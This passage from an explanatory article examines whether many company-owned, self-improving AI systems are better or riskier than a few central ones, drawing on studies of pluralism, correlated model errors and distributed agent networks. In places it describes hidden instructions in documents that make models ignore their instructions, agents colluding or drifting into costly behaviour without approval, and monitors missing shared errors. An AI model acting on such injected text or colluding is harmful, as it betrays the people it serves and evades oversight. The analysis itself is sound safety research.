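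The largest AI-run laboratory experiment with a clear result used a rented frontier model. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. That is more tests than the number of attempts in a TTT-Discover run, so a laboratory can provide feedback on that scale if the reactions are tiny and robots run them. The experiment also had a convenient numerical score and involved only one protein, advantages that are missing when a drug has to work in patients.

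In other cases, people have done the laboratory work to test an AI system's ideas. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its agent system Robin had proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments on cells, and Robin analysed the results. The hypothesis is promising and has some support, but ripasudil isn't yet a treatment for the disease.

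Ai2, a non-profit institute where Choi once led research, reported in August 2026 that its AutoDiscovery tool had helped researchers at the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute find and validate a new immune signal in one type of breast cancer. The partners also planned to run the tool locally to keep clinical data secure.

Analysing old data can be much faster than testing what the analysis suggests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that researchers working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents found possible biological mechanisms, which scientists still have to test.

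People can also disagree about whether a finding counts as a discovery. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in September that biologists disputed Anthropic's claim that its agents had made one. The biologists considered the pattern the agents had found to be routine work. TTT-Discover avoids such disputes by defining a discovery as any solution that scores above the known record, but biology seldom has such records.

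Zitnik concludes that laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Noeri promises that full cycle, but the published laboratory examples don't show that a small model can run it.

### Discovery Loop's much larger budget

Discovery Loop has a similar aim to Noeri's and about 11 times as much money. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced $1.2 billion from investors including Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures and Alphabet (*Our Seed Round*, 2026). Its founding team has 43 people, compared with 19 at Noeri, including Noeri's founders.

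Noeri and Discovery Loop both rely on improvement loops, but Noeri wants to run them on each customer's work, while Discovery Loop has started with its own. Dean says the company has run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which agents try to improve its models, its computing systems and parts of future projects. He doesn't define a loop, so the number is hard to compare with other figures. The announcement contains no scientific result. Dean also says his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but he doesn't say how the company measured this.

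The difference in funding matters more when a search needs laboratory experiments. At $500 a run, Noeri's $110 million would pay for 220,000 searches of the kind in the TTT-Discover paper, far more than the number of good problems it could find. At the invented laboratory's prices, the same money would pay for about 215 searches, and Discovery Loop's funding would pay for about 2,300. Noeri may not have to pay for the laboratory work itself, because a drug company that buys its software will probably have its own laboratory and decades of results.

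## Would many company-owned AIs be better than a few central ones?

Choi and Guestrin claim that everyone would be better off with many AIs. Good results for Noeri's customers couldn't confirm this, because the claim is about society as a whole.

"Plural" can mean that AIs have many owners, that they behave differently from one another, or that they represent many people's values. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one model can have 1,000 owners and still behave alike, and a single owner's model could reflect many people's values. The argument about power depends on many owners, and the argument about blind spots depends on different behaviour.

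### Many values

Choi's earlier research on pluralism was about values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen, Choi and colleagues defined three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its centre to cars, and 60% of residents are in favour.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective the user asks for, such as a shopkeeper's or a cyclist's.
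- A *distributionally pluralistic* model matches the population, so about 60% of its answers favour the closure.

Sorensen and colleagues gave evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) offers the explanation that such training mostly aims at people's average preferences, and that a supplier wanting a consistent product has little reason to preserve disagreement.

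Later work made the idea easier to test. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the question of whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can be pluralistic on average and still give up other views to please an individual user.

None of this requires many AIs. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) comes closest to Noeri's version. It treats plurality between organisations as a kind of steerable pluralism, in which each organisation's model follows that organisation's policy. In one of the fields it tested, models that followed the policy's reasoning to very different degrees were about equally accurate, so a company that checks only results may not know which values its AI applies. Those values also belong to the organisation. If a hundred banks each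 steer a model towards their own lending policy, the models represent the banks and not the people who apply for loans.

### How alike different models are

Choi also co-wrote *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how similar different models' answers are. The team gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The main results cover 25 models. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then scored each pair of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

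*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between models in the original study.

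Some sameness remains. With settings meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs from a single model still scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and neither team measured how often they make it today.

For a company that processes invoices, it matters more whether models make the same errors than whether they use the same metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the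 same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts any capable model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They also tested a way to predict which models fail together. If C(x) is the size of a text x after a program has compressed it, then the distance between texts x and y is

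NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)],

where xy is the two texts joined together. If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the pair to 130, the texts share many patterns and the distance is 0.3. If the pair needs 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure to reflect the order of the characters and applied it to 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Similarity of meaning, the measure used in *Artificial Hivemind*, barely predicted this agreement, which was 0.141 at one end of that measure and 0.139 at the other. That study's scores are therefore little help in predicting whether two companies' AIs will make the same mistakes.

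The supplier's name is also a poor guide to whether two models will make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in a fact-checking experiment, a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. How closely models' results match also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on repeated attempts at several problems. The scores rose and fell together on a route-planning problem, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.50, but tended to move in opposite directions on a problem about molecules.

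### What shared errors do to plurality

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) converts correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten were worth 2.2. At that correlation, even a million different models would be worth only 2.5, because the effective number of independent forecasters (N_eff) can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

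In the earlier example of 1,000 companies that screen payments for fraud, an average of 50 lose money however alike their AIs are, but the typical variation around that average depends on the correlation:

| The companies' AIs | Correlation | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated blind spots | 0 | 7 companies |
| Different models, as in the forecasting study | 0.40 | 138 companies |
| The same model, with identical failures | 1 | 218 companies |

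Using different models removes a little over a third of the variation, while using models with unrelated errors would remove 97%. But the 0.40 correlation comes from forecasting and probably overstates the problem, since some questions are hard for everyone and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which probably overstate the problem for the same reason.

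Computer programs give a cleaner test, because every problem can have a correct program. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Whether a company's own data makes its AI different

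These studies mostly compare models from different developers. Noeri's customers may have even less variety to start with, since all its published benchmark systems started from just two families of base models. Ecologists have a measure that shows the difficulty. If w is the share of systems built on each base model, the effective number of base models is

D = exp(−Σ w ln w).

Suppose 1,000 companies each own one system, with 500 of the systems built on one base model, 300 on a second and 200 on a third. D is 1,000 if we group the systems by owner, but only about 2.8 if we group them by base model.

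Whether those systems fail alike depends on how much fine-tuning changes them. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which all the models in a group fail together by the rate expected if their failures were unrelated. Two models that each fail on 10% of cases would both fail on 1% by chance. If they both fail on 3%, the ratio is 3.

Bommasani and colleagues adapted one language model to four text-sorting tasks in three ways. Failures were most alike when the base model's weights stayed fixed and only a small classifier on top learned the task. Changing less than 0.1% of the base weights made failures about as varied as changing all of them. This result is encouraging for Noeri, whose researchers work on lightweight updates. In a separate test on photographs, models trained from scratch on the same pictures failed in more similar ways than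 models that shared a base. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the common training data was the reason, and in their other experiments, sharing data generally made failures more alike. The models were small and classified text or images, so the results may not apply to today's agents.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) also started from identical copies of a small model. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. A single model predicted real text best at first, because it had trained on all the text. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, while the single model quickly got worse.

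Training the copies on random slices of the same text was therefore enough to make them usefully different, and companies' records differ far more than those slices do. But to get this variety, each company's model has to learn from less data. The main experiment also favoured variety, because after the first round its models learned only from text that models had written, whereas a company's improvement loop also gets corrections from people.

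Fine-tuning is less likely to remove weaknesses unrelated to the training task. For example, attackers can write text that makes a model ignore its instructions. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attacks designed for a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks designed for unrelated models. Suppose the invented wholesaler trains a model on invoices, and a bakery chain trains the same model on shift planning. The two resulting models will probably make different mistakes about freight and holidays, but the same hidden instruction in a document might work on both.

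Two base models can also share weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that developers train many open models on the outputs of a few frontier models, which may pass on hidden defects. Noeri's customers would also share its loop. If the loop's acceptance test regularly missed one kind of harmful change, every customer's system could develop the same fault, whatever its base model.

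### Who gains power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has voiced a fear much like Choi and Guestrin's. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He added that people might accept this, giving up liberty for safety, because they fear AI escaping human control. Wheatley takes the remark as a reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

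Altman runs one of the few companies that would have such control, and OpenAI's strongest models are closed. His statement is weak evidence about what OpenAI will do, but it shows that worry about concentration isn't only a sales argument for smaller companies. The market is already concentrated. In Menlo's 2026 survey, nearly all spending on model access went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

If 1,000 companies owned their AI, those three providers would have less power over prices and over what customers may do. The public wouldn't automatically gain the power they lost. A job applicant, for example, has no more say over an employer's own AI than over one the employer rents. Base-model developers and chipmakers would also keep their influence.

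The public can benefit if companies' AIs behave differently, because someone turned away by one company can try another. Kim and colleagues tested this with real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulation, each employer ranks the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers all use the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer uses a model picked at random from 20, about 20% get none. If each ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would get none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected everywhere, even though the models' errors were correlated. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs.

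Employers won't necessarily choose that variety. In the same simulation, they hired best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though such models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off. Variety needn't reduce accuracy, since many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, but an employer has little reason to look for a model that disagrees with its competitors'.

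Power would spread to the public more directly if patients' groups, trade unions, cooperatives and public hospitals also owned AI systems. Noeri's thesis does not rule this out, but these organizations would need the money and staff to run an improvement loop.

### The case that many changing systems are more dangerous

If a supplier finds a dangerous flaw in a central model, it can correct or withdraw the model for every customer at once. Companies that have downloaded the weights are protected from the supplier's decisions, but for the same reason the supplier can't correct or recall a faulty copy.

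Many company-owned AIs would also be harder to inspect. A supplier that releases a new version every month gives inspectors 12 versions a year to check. If 1,000 companies each changed their own system every week, inspectors would have 52,000 versions a year to check, and they would learn little about the next version by testing the current one. Slowing development would require 1,000 owners to cooperate, when each has competitors that might not slow down.

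Interaction between systems could be worse than either problem. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might arise from a network of agents that aren't AGI individually. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses trends. Together they can write the report, which none of them could do alone. If the network gained enough skills, it might become what they call a *patchwork AGI*.

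A network of agents owned by different companies could become more capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network is never released as a whole, so there is no obvious point at which to test it. Its abilities could grow slowly or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Responsibility is also hard to trace, because each company controls only its own agent. Because cheap specialised agents are good enough for most tasks, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect economic pressure to produce this sort of network, which is close to the future Noeri wants.

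Even when each owner approves the changes to its own AI, those changes can combine to cause harm. Suppose the wholesaler's agent learns to pay separate freight charges without asking a clerk, and a supplier's billing agent learns that listing more charges as "freight" gets invoices paid faster. Each change passes its owner's tests, because those tests use invoices from before the other agent changed. Together, the changes raise the wholesaler's costs, although neither manager approved a change that would do so on its own.

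Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The market layer would keep agents away from the open internet and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they affect the real world. They note that layers protect well only if they fail in different ways. Shared errors between models are therefore a problem here too, because a monitoring model may miss exactly what the agents get wrong. The proposal is for a future network and has not yet been tested on a real one. Later work such as *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) addresses the legal and financial side.

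### The reply in favour of many systems

Companies that rent a central model also run agents that deal with one another, so renting doesn't prevent unforeseen interactions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may coordinate especially well. This is useful if the copies are doing what people want, but dangerous if it helps a buyer's agent and a seller's agent collude.

A central failure also leaves few working systems to fall back on. Ramez Naam makes a safety case for many AIs in his essay *two ai futures to choose from*. He argues that with only one AI, safety depends on its makers having designed it almost perfectly, whereas with many it comes from resilience and other people's ability to respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though that isn't in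 itself an argument for company ownership.

Narrow systems may also be easier to limit. The wholesaler can stop its agent from paying more than $5,000 without a signature, or from sending money to a new account. A supplier can't set such limits for a general model whose customers do thousands of different jobs. But these limits come from the agent's permissions, not its weights, so the wholesaler could put the same limits on a rented model. An open-weight model fine-tuned on invoices can probably still write code. An AI that makes its own tools and looks for new opportunities, as Noeri promises, is also harder to keep narrow.

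Recall may not be hopeless either. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes a way to work out which models descend from which. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, and the model's descendants should inherit some of that increase. If this works reliably, investigators could find the systems built on a faulty base model even if their owners had renamed them, though the owners would still have to fix those systems.

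### Evidence that would decide between them

The answer depends largely on how many companies' AI systems fail at once and how long repairs take. Suppose 1,000 companies rent one model that has one serious flaw a year, and the supplier fixes it in a day. That is 1,000 company-days of faulty AI a year. Now suppose the companies own their systems, which fall into five groups of 200, and each group shares one serious flaw a year, unrelated to the flaws in the other groups. If repairs also take a day, the total is still 1,000 company-days, but if owners need 30 days, it is 30,000.

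By this measure, many systems can at best equal one. They can do better only if failures cause more harm when they happen at the same time than when they are spread over the year, as they would for payments or hospitals. If the harm per day grows with the square of the number of companies affected, the five groups do less harm as long as owners can make a repair in less than five days. More generally, the number of truly independent groups must exceed the factor by which repairs slow down.

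Researchers could give a hundred companies' owned systems the same unfamiliar cases, including attacks, and compare how often the systems fail together with how often customers of a single rented model do. Grouping the systems by base model would show whether the companies' own data had made much difference. To measure how quickly owners make repairs, researchers could publish a flaw in a widely used open-weight model and record how many owners had fixed it after a day, a week and a month.

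Testing how owned systems interact would take a different experiment, in which they trade with each other in a sandbox for months while each keeps learning. Running copies of a single rented model in the same market would show whether the harm comes from having many owners or just many agents. If costs rose or safeguards failed only among the owned systems, and owners had approved every change to their own systems, that would be strong evidence for the safety objection.
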